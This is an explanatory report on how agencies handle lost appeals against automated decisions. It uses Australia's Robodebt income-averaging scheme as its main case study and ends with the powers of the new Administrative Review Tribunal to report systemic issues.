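# Whether lost appeals lead agencies to correct automated decision systems

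## How an appeal could correct a system and not just one decision

Government agencies use software to make, or help officials make, large numbers of decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit and how much, who owes money back, and whose payments stop. Someone who thinks a decision is wrong can usually challenge it, first inside the agency and then before an independent tribunal or a court. Many of these challenges succeed, but a successful challenge does not necessarily lead the agency to correct the software.

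Suppose a claimant gets a letter demanding that she repay part of a benefit. She appeals, and the tribunal finds that the agency's program counted one month's wages twice. The agency cancels her debt. Unless someone at the agency also finds and fixes the fault in the program, it can count another claimant's wages twice and send him the same letter.

Cancelling her debt is case-level correction, in which the agency changes the decision only for the person who appealed. System-level correction happens when the agency changes the rule, guidance or code that produced the error, for everyone it affects. Lawyers have long hoped for both. Gerard Brennan, a former Chief Justice of Australia, argued in 1996 that tribunals exist to improve agencies' first decisions as well as to do justice in single cases. His remark opens the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), an investigation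 by Australia's federal complaints body into what four agencies do with tribunal outcomes. Technical writing on automated decisions can be narrower. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving a person information she can use to demand that someone revoke a past decision about her, which covers only case-level correction. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI. The paper separates individual challenges from collective ones.

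### Who reviews a decision, and who has to follow the ruling

The first step is usually internal review, in which the agency looks at its decision again. In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, must normally ask for this kind of review, called mandatory reconsideration, before they can appeal.

After that comes a first-level tribunal. In benefit cases it typically carries out merits review, which means it decides the case afresh in the agency's place, on both facts and law. It can weigh evidence that the original official never saw. Judicial review is narrower, because a court decides only whether the agency acted lawfully. If the agency did not, the court typically sends the case back for a new decision.

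Whether a ruling helps the stranger with the second letter depends largely on whether it sets a precedent, meaning that later decision-makers must follow it. Unlike most junior bodies, senior ones set precedents. Legal Action Group's *Precedent*, a chapter in a textbook on British tribunals, sets out the rules used for the right-hand column here.

| Stage in a UK benefit case | What happens | Who must follow the result |
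|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reconsideration | The department looks again at its own decision | The department, in that case |
| First-tier Tribunal | A panel or judge decides the case afresh | The department, in that case |
| Upper Tribunal | Judges mainly hear appeals from the First-tier Tribunal | Officials and the First-tier Tribunal, in later cases too |
| Court of Appeal | Judges hear appeals from the Upper Tribunal | Officials and all tribunals, in later cases too |

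There are decent reasons why first-level rulings do not bind later decisions. A 2001 review of British tribunals pointed out that many panels sit across the country, with very different experience, each looking at one person's case, and that nobody could expect them to reach a single view of the law. A binding mistake would also spread to other cases. But without binding rulings, an agency can lose a hundred first-level appeals on the same point and break no rule of precedent when it makes the same decision again. Someone has to appeal to a higher level to get a binding ruling. The claimant who has just won has no reason to do so. The agency has a reason if it expects to win, but if it expects to lose, it may well prefer to keep losing first-level appeals than risk a ruling that binds it.

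### The six steps

For an appeal that the agency loses to correct a system, the appeal body must give reasons, and someone must record them and find patterns across cases. The agency must then accept or contest the ruling, change the rule or code, and reopen past decisions. A binding ruling can remove the need to find a pattern, because one case is then enough, but most appeals never produce a binding ruling.

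The agency must tell the claimant how it reached its decision, or she will not know what to challenge, and the tribunal must explain why it disagreed, or the agency will learn only that it lost. Rosie Mears (2024), in *You reap what you code*, describes how the agency's explanations fall short in Universal Credit. When the department changes an award, the new payment statement overwrites the old one, so a claimant cannot compare the two. Mears works for the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, whose researchers also found that officials turned away requests for mandatory reconsideration because they believed the decision was right. Any errors in those decisions may never reach a tribunal. Outsiders cannot look for the faulty rule themselves because the department does not publish the source code, according to the scorecard for CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023). Software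 that drafts explanations would not solve the problem either. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an explanation must reflect the actual reasons for a decision, and acknowledges that it is hard to check whether officials' own explanations do.

Next, the staff who handle the appeal have to record the tribunal's reasons where colleagues can search them. The legal scholar Robert Thomas writes that British departments mostly put the ruling in the case file and leave it there (*Administrative Justice, Better Decisions, and Organisational Learning*, 2014). Appeals that settle or lapse do not even leave a ruling to file, because the agency offers or makes a better decision before the tribunal rules. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that Comcare, the federal workers' compensation agency, settles about 75% of its tribunal cases, and the agency that runs the national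 disability scheme settles about 74% of its planning cases. None of the four agencies the Ombudsman investigated put any emphasis on analysing why it had settled.

Analysts have to compare many lost appeals to see whether they share a cause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that agencies sometimes treated merits review as insignificant and left it to relatively junior in-house lawyers, and that lessons frequently stayed within the legal teams. The people who make decisions or maintain the software then never hear of them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule amendments that follow, which would let outsiders do some of the comparison.

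Once somebody has noticed the problem, senior officials and their lawyers must either accept the ruling and apply it to everyone, or contest it in a higher tribunal or court. An agency fails when it does neither and simply pays the one claimant and carries on as before, as happened in Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising welfare debts. Lawyers call it non-acquiescence when an agency obeys a ruling in the case decided but refuses to apply its reasoning to others. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the four agencies had little interest in appealing rulings they thought wrong but not significant. Officers at all four said their agencies rarely started test cases, which a party pursues to settle a legal question affecting many others.

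This practice can fairly be defended on the grounds that appeals cost money and a ruling that depends on one person's facts would settle nothing for anyone else. That defence doesn't apply to a ruling about a coded rule, which affects everyone subject to the rule. Australia's tax office takes a different approach. Since the mid-1990s it has helped taxpayers pay for test cases, because it considers an authoritative answer worth having even when it might lose.

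Who changes the rule depends on where the fault is. Parliament or a minister has to amend legislation, a policy team rewrites guidance, and programmers alter code when somebody with authority asks them to. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance for officials who instruct Australia's legislative drafters, says that a law authorising automated decisions must nominate, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility for them. This requirement establishes who answers for a decision, but not who reads the tribunal's rulings and asks the programmers to change the code.

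The last step is remediation, which means finding and correcting past decisions made with the same error. An agency can easily skip it by fixing the code for future cases and waiting for complaints about old ones. It may also lack what its staff need to do the work, which includes the old data, a record of how the system reached each decision, and sometimes an earlier version of the rules, because a decision about 2022 has to follow the law of 2022. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide written with two other Australian agencies, advises providing for these needs at the design stage and drawing up a remediation plan before the system starts work. It lists options ranging from remaking decisions one by one to waiving debts on a large scale.

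### What automation changes

Officials deciding cases by hand make many different mistakes, while a program with one wrong rule makes the same mistake every time the rule applies. This repetition is bad for the people affected, but it should make the system easier to correct, because one edit can fix the mistake in every future case.

Editing the software can fix only some of the errors in an automated system. Mears separates errors that the software's design produces by itself, errors that staff make because the design misleads them, and errors that staff make on their own. In her example of the first kind, Universal Credit's software automatically deducts carer's allowance, a separate benefit, from a claimant's award. But if the claimant starts getting the allowance after her Universal Credit claim has begun, the software does not automatically add the extra amount that carers can receive.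 An edit would fix that error but would not stop an official from misreading the law.

Before a ruling can change an automated system, someone must turn it into a business rule, which is a plain statement of conditions and results, and then into a change request that programmers can carry out and test. The Ombudsman's guide recommends tagging each coded rule with the section of the Act it comes from. If a tribunal later reinterprets that section, staff can look up the rules that depend on it.

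A case from Australia shows that software can fail to reflect a change in the law even when Parliament makes the change explicitly. Until April 2022, the law said that an official "must" reduce or cancel a job seeker's payment after persistent failures to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may", and from then on the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that, until July 2024, the software still cancelled payments as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse. This affected 964 people. The employment department's policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automated process worked, the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the amendment implied, and quality checks at two agencies missed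 the error.

The government then commissioned a review of the department's system. According to the department's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (DEWR, 2025), the reviewers examined whether staff could trace the coded rules back to law and policy. In December 2025, after a second Ombudsman report on the cancellations, the department accepted the recommendations addressed to it (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*, 2025). Two agencies overlooked a change in their own statute for more than two years, so an agency is probably even more likely to overlook a first-level ruling in a case file.

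One remedy is to write law as code from the start, so that there is less to translate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes such efforts in New Zealand, Denmark, France and New South Wales, and finds that most of the work is still at the pilot stage. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a shortage of people fluent in both law and logic as the obstacle, and suggests having language models translate law into code, formal systems verify the result and humans adjudicate.

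All of this assumes that a person wrote the rules and can edit them. A statistical model learns thousands or millions of numerical weights from past cases, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "count wages once". If a tribunal ruled that an agency had wrongly treated a claimant's illness as a sign of fraud, the agency would know the legal fault but not which part of the model to change. It could remove an input, retrain the model on different data, change the score at which it flags people, add a human check or withdraw the model altogether. Most of these would change results for people whose decisions were fine. The agency would then have to test the new version on many cases to learn whether the fault had gone.

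An appeal also applies a different standard from the one developers use. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) puts an appeals process at one end of a spectrum and the usual machine-learning measure of accuracy at the other. An appeal tests one decision, while accuracy is measured across all of them. A developer can therefore accept that the claimant was right and still reply that the model performs as expected. Nobody could say the same of a rule that counts wages twice.

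### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, and one bad rule makes 10,000 of them wrong. Of the people who get a wrong decision, 5% (500) appeal, and 80% of those (400) win. So the appeals correct 400 decisions and leave 9,600 wrong, including 100 where the claimant appealed and lost. The table compares this with other possibilities, assuming that any change to the rule comes at the end of the first year.

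| What happens | First-year errors corrected | First-year errors left | New errors in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% appeal, rule stays | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Everyone affected appeals, rule stays | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% appeal, agency changes the rule only | 400 | 9,600 | 0 |
| Agency changes the rule and reopens all past decisions | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Even universal appeals, which no tribunal could cope with, do nothing about the second year. And changing the rule does nothing for the 9,600.

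The agency may not see any of this in its figures. Suppose that 2% of the 90,000 people with correct decisions also appeal, and that 10% of them win, say because they bring new evidence. The tribunal then hears 2,300 appeals and changes 580 decisions. The overturn rate, the share of appeals decided at a hearing that change the agency's decision, is about 25%. That looks unremarkable next to the 44% Thomas gives for British appeals over a sickness benefit in 2013–14. Only someone who has recorded the reasons can tell that 400 of the 580 losses have the same cause.

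Appeals are also a poor guide to the total number of errors because so few people appeal, but they can still disprove an exaggerated claim of accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) makes this argument about content moderation on online platforms, and it applies to agencies too. If the agency claims that 99.7% of its decisions are right, it allows for 300 errors, so 400 genuine reversals disprove the claim. The same reversals could not disprove a claim of 99%, which allows for 1,000 errors, even though the true figure is 90%. The check works only with reversals that reveal a real error, so the other 180 must be excluded first.

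### When a lost appeal proves little

Those 180 matter. Thomas warns against treating the share of successful appeals as a measure of bad first decisions, since a tribunal may have new evidence or may take a different view of the same evidence. Careful people disagree about how disabled someone is, or whether two people live as a couple, so a tribunal's disagreement with an official on these questions does not show a fault in the system.

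When an appeal succeeds on new evidence, the agency may still be at fault. Australia's disability agency told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that many applicants give the tribunal information that the first official never had. The Ombudsman replied that this might equally point to flawed first decisions, weak internal review, or unclear advice about what information mattered. Thomas makes the same point in arguing for organisational learning: if appeals regularly succeed on new evidence, the department should find out why it did not collect that evidence earlier. Sometimes the cause will be a question missing from an online form, in which case the program needs changing.

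Tribunals also get the law wrong. An agency that rewrote its code after every defeat would eventually apply one panel's mistake to everyone. When the agency's lawyers honestly believe a ruling is wrong, the better course is to appeal and get a decision that binds both the agency and the tribunal.

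## Robodebt: tribunal losses the agency neither contested nor followed

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt from 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Its lawyers reviewed rulings against the scheme's central calculation, found no legal error in them and advised against appeals. The department kept using the same calculation for other people until November 2019.

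Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) sets out the commission's findings chapter by chapter. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink service and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation and policy.

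### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so many recipients with casual or part-time jobs have to report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office's records, which came from employers, gave only a total for a longer period, often a year. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal that heard these cases, explains that Robodebt's software divided this total by the number of fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one. If this average was higher than the earnings the person had reported, Centrelink asked them to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or Centrelink did not accept their explanation, it assumed that it had overpaid them and added a 10% "recovery fee".

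This example uses invented, simplified rates. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. Then she loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting that she has no earnings. The agency deducts half of any earnings above A$100 in a fortnight from that fortnight's benefit.

| Period | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | Correct deduction from benefit | Deduction using the average |
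|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnights 1–13, in work | A$1,000 | A$500 | No benefit paid | No benefit paid |
| Fortnights 14–26, on benefit | A$0 | A$500 | A$0 | A$200 |

Averaging her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. Subtracting A$100 and halving the rest gives a deduction of A$200 from each of her 13 benefit payments. Although she owes nothing, Centrelink asks her to repay A$2,600, plus a recovery fee that brings the bill to A$2,860.

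If she had earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year, the average would have been right, so officials could legitimately use averaging when other evidence showed steady earnings. Before Robodebt they rarely used it, and usually with the recipient's agreement. But people who claim benefits for part of a year often do so because their earnings have changed. In 2014, while still developing the idea, Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That December, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The government went ahead without changing the law.

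Robodebt also required recipients to find the evidence to disprove the agency's figure, sometimes for work as far back as 2010–11, the earliest year in the scheme according to an overview of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Previously, a compliance officer had reviewed the most suspicious cases and often asked the employer for more information. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of the people Human Services tried to contact did not respond. From 2017–18 to 2019–20, the department used averaging for 52% to 66% of debt calculations, depending on the year and the version of the program.

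### A tribunal whose rulings few people could read

Anyone who disputed a Robodebt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which carried out merits review in two tiers. At the first tier, a tribunal member heard the recipient in private, without the department present, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask for a second-tier review, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

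Recipients who won had no reason to appeal, so whenever the department lost, it alone decided whether the case would lead to a ruling the public could read. If it did not appeal, the next recipient with the same kind of debt could go into a hearing without knowing the argument that had won the earlier case, that an average does not prove what someone earned. Privacy is a good reason to close such hearings, but the inquiry saw no obvious reason why the tribunal could not have published its decisions on significant points of law with names removed.

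Terry Carney, a legal scholar who had sat on the tribunal's first tier, pointed out in April 2018 that Centrelink had an absolute right to appeal to the second tier whenever it thought a ruling was wrong. In AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), he suggested that it had not appealed because it feared public scrutiny.

### The ruling of March 2017

Carney had already tried to make the department defend averaging. In a first-tier case, he used a power in the tribunal's statute to require the department to make written submissions on particular questions of law. He also invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend. Kyrou reports that the department left two of Carney's questions unanswered in its submissions and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

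On 8 March 2017 Carney set the department's decision aside. He held that an average calculated from tax data was not enough to prove an overpayment and could not create a debt in law. He directed Human Services to recalculate the debt without averaging, using fortnightly salary records that it had the legal power to obtain.

Human Services could have used the same method for everyone, but it would have needed far more work per case, and the inquiry concluded that the government could not achieve its promised savings without averaging. Human Services therefore had a strong reason not to look closely at the ruling.

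A Human Services lawyer reviewed the ruling, concluded that it contained no error of law and saw no grounds for appeal, and a second lawyer agreed. Staff then added it to a running summary of tribunal decisions about the online system. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, sent versions of the summary to the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, in April and May 2017. Staff had recorded the tribunal's reasons and begun to compare similar cases, which many agencies never do, but nobody decided what the department should do if Carney was right.

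Bundy told the inquiry she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The inquiry thought the ruling's significance must have been obvious to her, and blamed a culture in which officers did not question the foundations of the scheme. Musolino accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring legal issues from tribunal decisions.

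Human Services had opportunities to correct the software, because it was already changing it. After heavy press criticism over the summer, the minister, Alan Tudge, had ordered improvements to the online system. From February 2017 staff had to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, and until August the department suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but had not finished the review. The Attorney-General's Department records the inquiry's view that Tudge wanted both to make the system easier to use and to repair its public image. He was not open to any significant change to averaging itself. Bad publicity had produced changes within weeks, but they left the unlawful rule in place. The manual step did not fix this, because the rule gives the same wrong answer whether a person or a program applies it.

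Carney ruled against the scheme four more times, the last in September 2017. He testified that Cabinet rejected his reappointment that same month, which he said surprised him (ABC News, 2023). The timing does not prove that his rulings were the reason.

By then senior officials had also learned of his argument from another source. In July 2017 Peter Hanks, a leading barrister, presented a paper about the scheme at an administrative law conference. A Human Services lawyer emailed summaries to Musolino while Hanks was still speaking, and that evening she sent a summary to the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell. The inquiry found that Musolino should have advised getting an outside legal opinion, and that Campbell had shown no apparent interest in the argument.

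Early in 2018 Musolino told Renée Leon, Campbell's successor at Human Services, about one of Carney's decisions, and Leon wrote back: "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that the department had not, because it had relied on the information it had at the time. The inquiry considered it reasonable for Leon, who was new to the post, to accept this from her chief counsel, but found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for assuring her that the legal position was strong.

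The tribunal ruled against the department again on 4 May 2018. Later that month, a lawyer recommended in writing against pursuing a challenge because it would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. Social Services discontinued the appeal that had begun in the case. This advice is the best evidence that secrecy was a motive, but it came from one lawyer in one case. Carney told the ABC that he was speculating about whether the department knew it would have lost.

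Two months later, staff at Social Services who doubted that averaging was lawful asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm sent a draft in August 2018, which the department paid for but never had finalised. The inquiry found that the branch manager who had ordered the advice must have realised it would be a serious problem for Campbell, who was by then secretary of Social Services. Human Services was still raising unlawful debts more than a year after the draft arrived.

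### How many rulings there were

Carney made only a small share of the tribunal's decisions on averaging. Citing the Royal Commission's report, Kyrou counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. On these figures, about four in five decisions that took a position on averaging went against it.

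As minister for government services, Bill Shorten gave Parliament a figure of 424 in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Both men describe decisions that rejected averaging for all or part of a debt, so the difference of seven hardly matters. The Royal Commission issued a corrected report four days after the first, and the two men may have used different versions.

In all 431 decisions, the tribunal was not satisfied that the department had calculated the debt accurately, because it had used averaging. Only some decisions also held that debts based on averaging were unlawful. Politicians have often made a stronger claim, and the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a chapter from a Senate committee's report, quotes a statement that the tribunal found the approach unlawful in hundreds of decisions. The count also covers more than two years after the government gave up averaging,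 so some of the decisions may have come too late to warn anyone.

The Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018), citing figures that officials gave a Senate committee that year, reports that the tribunal's first tier had decided 416 Robodebt appeals by the end of March 2018. The tribunal left 265 debts unchanged, varied 10 and set aside 141. If it had changed only 151 decisions by then, most of the 431 rulings probably came later, and Human Services had seen relatively few of them by March 2017.

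These figures give an overturn rate of 36%, but a manager could not have learned from that rate that members who considered averaging mostly rejected it. But Carney's reasoning applied to anyone whose debt rested on averaging alone, so Human Services needed only one ruling, not 431, to find the fault, as long as somebody read it and either accepted it or appealed.

### Testing the department's reasons

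Human Services could not simply disregard tribunal rulings, because the Social Security (Administration) Act requires the secretary to have due regard to relevant decisions when administering the law. The secretary may still reject a ruling after considering it carefully, but the inquiry found that officials had not informed the secretary of the adverse decisions. The copy of Carney's decision that Leon received in 2018 seems to have been an exception, and it came with an assurance that nothing was wrong.

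The department also had to meet Australia's model litigant standard, which requires government parties to deal fairly in legal disputes. In the tribunal, this meant giving members all the relevant information and doing its best to help them reach the right decision. The department was also supposed to report significant legal issues to the Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees the government's legal work, but it did not report any of the tribunal's Robodebt rulings.

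Human Services' main justification for carrying on was that tribunal members disagreed with each other, so it felt free to reject the reasoning in the adverse decisions. The argument has some merit, since no department can follow two contradictory rulings. But when members disagree about a point of law that affects hundreds of thousands of people, the department should ask a higher tier to settle it, and Human Services never completed such an appeal.

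The department also helped keep tribunal members divided by not telling those who heard later cases about the rulings against averaging, or that it had not appealed them. The government argued before the inquiry that this did not breach the model litigant duty, but the inquiry rejected the argument.

The favourable rulings also gave the agency little support. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's explanation that the 114 decisions accepting averaging carried less weight because they did not consider the statute. Human Services had given the tribunal members little help with the statute. Shorten told Parliament that in more than 500 tribunal cases the government's lawyers never argued that any law permitted averaging.

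Workload is a more sympathetic excuse, although Bundy's own staff had found the important rulings on averaging and put them in a summary. The New Daily reported that her branch had 400 people and dealt with 13,000 decisions a year, so a few rulings could easily have got lost. The inquiry agreed that the department had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions as a group. But Bundy still needed to read one of the rulings in the summary, or ask a lawyer what it meant for other debts.

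The department's lawyers had a different reason for not appealing Carney's ruling. They could find no error of law in it. That explains their decision, but it makes the department's later behaviour harder to defend, because if Carney had made no legal error, averaging alone could not prove a debt against anybody. Bundy accepted at the inquiry that by not appealing, the department had in effect admitted that Carney's decision was correct. In any case, the second tier offered a fresh merits review, so if the department disagreed with Carney, it could have gone there without finding an error of law.

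Some officials believed that averaging was good enough when nothing better was available. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) describes a view within Human Services that staff could rely on tax office data when they could not contact an employer. Musolino likewise told Leon that a decision-maker may use the best available evidence. The inquiry said that even the best available evidence must be capable of supporting the decision. In the worked example, an annual total of A$13,000 is equally consistent with earning A$500 every fortnight and with earning nothing while on benefit, and a lack of payslips does not make steady earnings more likely.

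The government also suggested that it had wanted to spare recipients further litigation. An appeal can be hard on someone who has just won, and the inquiry did not rule out that officials had considered this. But it doubted that recipients' welfare was the main concern of the lawyer who wrote the May 2018 advice. Even if the concern was genuine, the government's own litigation principles required officials to weigh it against wider interests. Here those included the legality of the entire program, which was sending thousands of other people demands for money they did not owe.

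Human Services thus practised non-acquiescence without announcing it. When an agency openly disagrees with a ruling, other claimants can at least learn that they have an argument, but most people affected by Robodebt could not. The inquiry recommended publishing first-tier rulings that involve significant conclusions of law, and the tribunal that replaced the AAT in October 2024 must by law do so.

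### The court cases that ended averaging

The government stopped only after recipients went to the Federal Court, where it faced judicial review in public. On 4 February 2019 a recipient named Masterton asked the court to review the decision to claim a debt from her. Five days later Human Services recalculated the debt. In May, the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia criticised the department for dropping a complainant's A$4,000 debt at a late stage, apparently in the same case, which the group saw as another attempt to avoid scrutiny (*EFA Condemns Centrelink Tactics To Avoid Scrutiny of Robodebt Program*, 2019).

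The inquiry also found that the department tried to avoid a judgment in Masterton's case. By 27 March 2019, the government's own legal service had advised in a draft that Masterton had good prospects of success on averaging. The department could then have conceded the point or let the court decide it. That month, the department had also persuaded the Commonwealth Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a forthcoming report, arguing that it might influence the court. The inquiry found that the real purpose of the removal was to avoid public and political scrutiny.

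Clearing one person's debt could remove her reason to sue, but others could still sue, and Deanna Amato filed a case on 6 June 2019. The draft advice in Masterton's case had also recommended getting a senior opinion, possibly from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's top lawyers. Officials took five months to prepare the request, and the opinion arrived on 24 September. In October, barristers who had considered the opinion advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. The court cases prompted the government to get this kind of independent advice, which it had not done after its tribunal losses.

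On 19 November 2019 the minister, Stuart Robert, announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. He described the change as "a refinement" that would affect a "small cohort". Australian Times reported that the government conceded every point in the test case a week before the hearing, after its legal advice had appeared in the press. The court then declared the debt notice invalid because the decision-maker could not have been satisfied that Amato owed the money.

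The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that the scheme ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful. That is a fair summary, but the court made its order in Amato's case after the government conceded, without a contested hearing.

The announcement came two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020, more than three years after that ruling.

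On the day of Robert's announcement, lawyers filed a class action, *Prygodicz*, to recover money for people who had already paid. In 2020 the government settled the case and decided to cancel every debt it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging. IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) puts the repayments at about A$746 million to 381,000 people, roughly A$2,000 each, and the debts written off at about A$1.75 billion. iTnews reported in September 2025 that the government had offered another A$475 million in compensation after an appeal against the settlement.

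The Federal Court said in a 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz*, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, that the department could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's rulings or appealing against them. Carney told ABC News that the unlawful process might have affected only a few hundred people if the department had acted on his decisions. That number is surely too low, since the Ombudsman already knew in 2017 that the scheme was affecting tens of thousands. Acting on the March 2017 ruling would have prevented most of the later debts, but Human Services would still have had to find and correct a great many earlier ones.

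Carney also thought that an appeal would have made his rulings public and could have halted the scheme. This is plausible but not certain, because the department could have settled with the recipient before the second tier ruled, much as it tried to dispose of Masterton's case. Kyrou acknowledges that an agency could do the same under the new tribunal's rules.

### What the anti-corruption commission found

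Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) names the six people the Royal Commission referred to it: Mark Withnell, Serena Wilson, Catherine Halbert, Musolino, Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the government approved the scheme and later became prime minister. It published its report on 11 March 2026, after an investigation involving more than 40 witnesses.

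According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

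Neither of the corruption findings concerns the tribunal. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), the NACC looked only at specific events in the referrals and did not re-examine the whole scheme. The event closest to the tribunal's rulings was Leon's questioning of Musolino in 2018 about whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino was among the four people the NACC cleared. Clearing her does not contradict the Royal Commission's criticism of her legal advice, since bad advice is not necessarily corrupt.

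The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in criminal proceedings, and the commission concluded that the remaining evidence could not prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt.

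## Australia's new tribunal and its duty to report systemic errors

Human Services could keep averaging incomes partly because its tribunal losses stayed private and nobody outside the department was responsible for comparing them. In 2024 Parliament replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) with the Administrative Review Tribunal and gave the new tribunal that responsibility. It opened on 14 October 2024, according to its *Corporate Plan 2025–26* (2025).

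The new tribunal still reviews the merits of decisions one case at a time, and its members still don't have to follow each other's rulings. In March 2024, while the tribunal's legislation was before Parliament, Kyrou, later its president, named five mechanisms that he was confident would prevent another Robodebt. The last column of this table gives the Royal Commission recommendation he linked to each, if any.

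| Mechanism | Section of the 2024 Act | What went wrong in Robodebt | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president reports systemic issues | 193(i) | Nobody outside the department compared rulings | None, but responds to the inquiry's findings |
| A senior panel rehears significant cases | 122 and 128 | No senior ruling settled the dispute over averaging | None |
| The Administrative Review Council returns | 246 and 249 | No independent body monitored tribunal decisions | 20.5 and 23.4 |
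| The tribunal can make an agency attend | 63(2) | The department stayed away from Carney's hearing | None |
| The tribunal must publish significant decisions | 113(2) | First-tier rulings against averaging stayed private | 20.4 |

### How the five mechanisms work

The Act does not define a systemic issue. Kyrou (2026), in *Identifying and Notifying Systemic Issues*, takes it to mean a problem that affects a number of decisions, harms the people they concern, and comes from an agency repeatedly applying the same policy, practice or reading of the law. A wrong rule in a program fits this description. The senior member in charge of each area of the tribunal must tell the president about such issues, and the president informs the minister, the agency and the Council. The agency or minister then has three months to tell the Council what they have done or propose to do. An agency can no longer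 stay silent, although it could presumably reply that it plans no action.

The senior panel is the Guidance and Appeals Panel, which has two or three members, including the president or a deputy president. It hears all the evidence afresh. A party that loses can ask for a rehearing, and the president can also send the panel a significant case that no member has yet decided. An issue can therefore reach the panel even if, as in Carney's cases, neither side appeals. The panel's rulings on significant issues normally become "guidance decisions", which most members must consider in later cases with similar facts or issues. Members can still disagree with these decisions, so they are not precedents.

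The Administrative Review Council advises on the whole system of administrative law. The government stopped funding it in 2015–16, as Robodebt was starting. Its members now include the tribunal's president, the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner and up to ten others. It can open an inquiry without a report from the president, and the Attorney-General must put its reports before Parliament. The Royal Commission also wanted it to help train public servants in administrative law.

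The other two mechanisms are simpler. First, Centrelink still normally does not attend first-level hearings, but the tribunal can now order it to, whereas Carney could only order written submissions. Second, the tribunal must publish a ruling if the president considers that it involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy or administration. Someone still has to identify such a ruling among the more than 65,000 cases the tribunal finishes each year.

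Together, the mechanisms help to record reasons, find patterns and make an agency take a position, but none of them requires an agency to change its code or reopen past decisions.

### Replaying March 2017

Kyrou considered how the new design would have handled Carney's first ruling. He thought the head of the welfare area would probably have told the president about it. The president could then have asked registry staff to find the next case about averaging and sent it to the panel. Human Services would have had to attend, the tribunal would have had to publish the result, and members hearing later Robodebt cases would have had to consider it.

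The department could still have avoided a ruling by offering that recipient a good settlement, which the panel would probably have just approved. Kyrou responds that the president could meanwhile have alerted ministers and asked the Council to investigate. Both steps would have been possible even if the case had settled.

The duty to report systemic errors is a good answer, but it relies on persuasion instead of a ruling. Tudge, the minister in 2017, was not open to significant changes to averaging, and a year later the department's chief counsel was still assuring her superiors that it had made no error. They could have answered a notice within three months and continued averaging. Kyrou posts his notices on the tribunal's website, so the main difference is that recipients and their lawyers would have known about an argument that the department was keeping to itself.

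### What agencies did with tribunal outcomes

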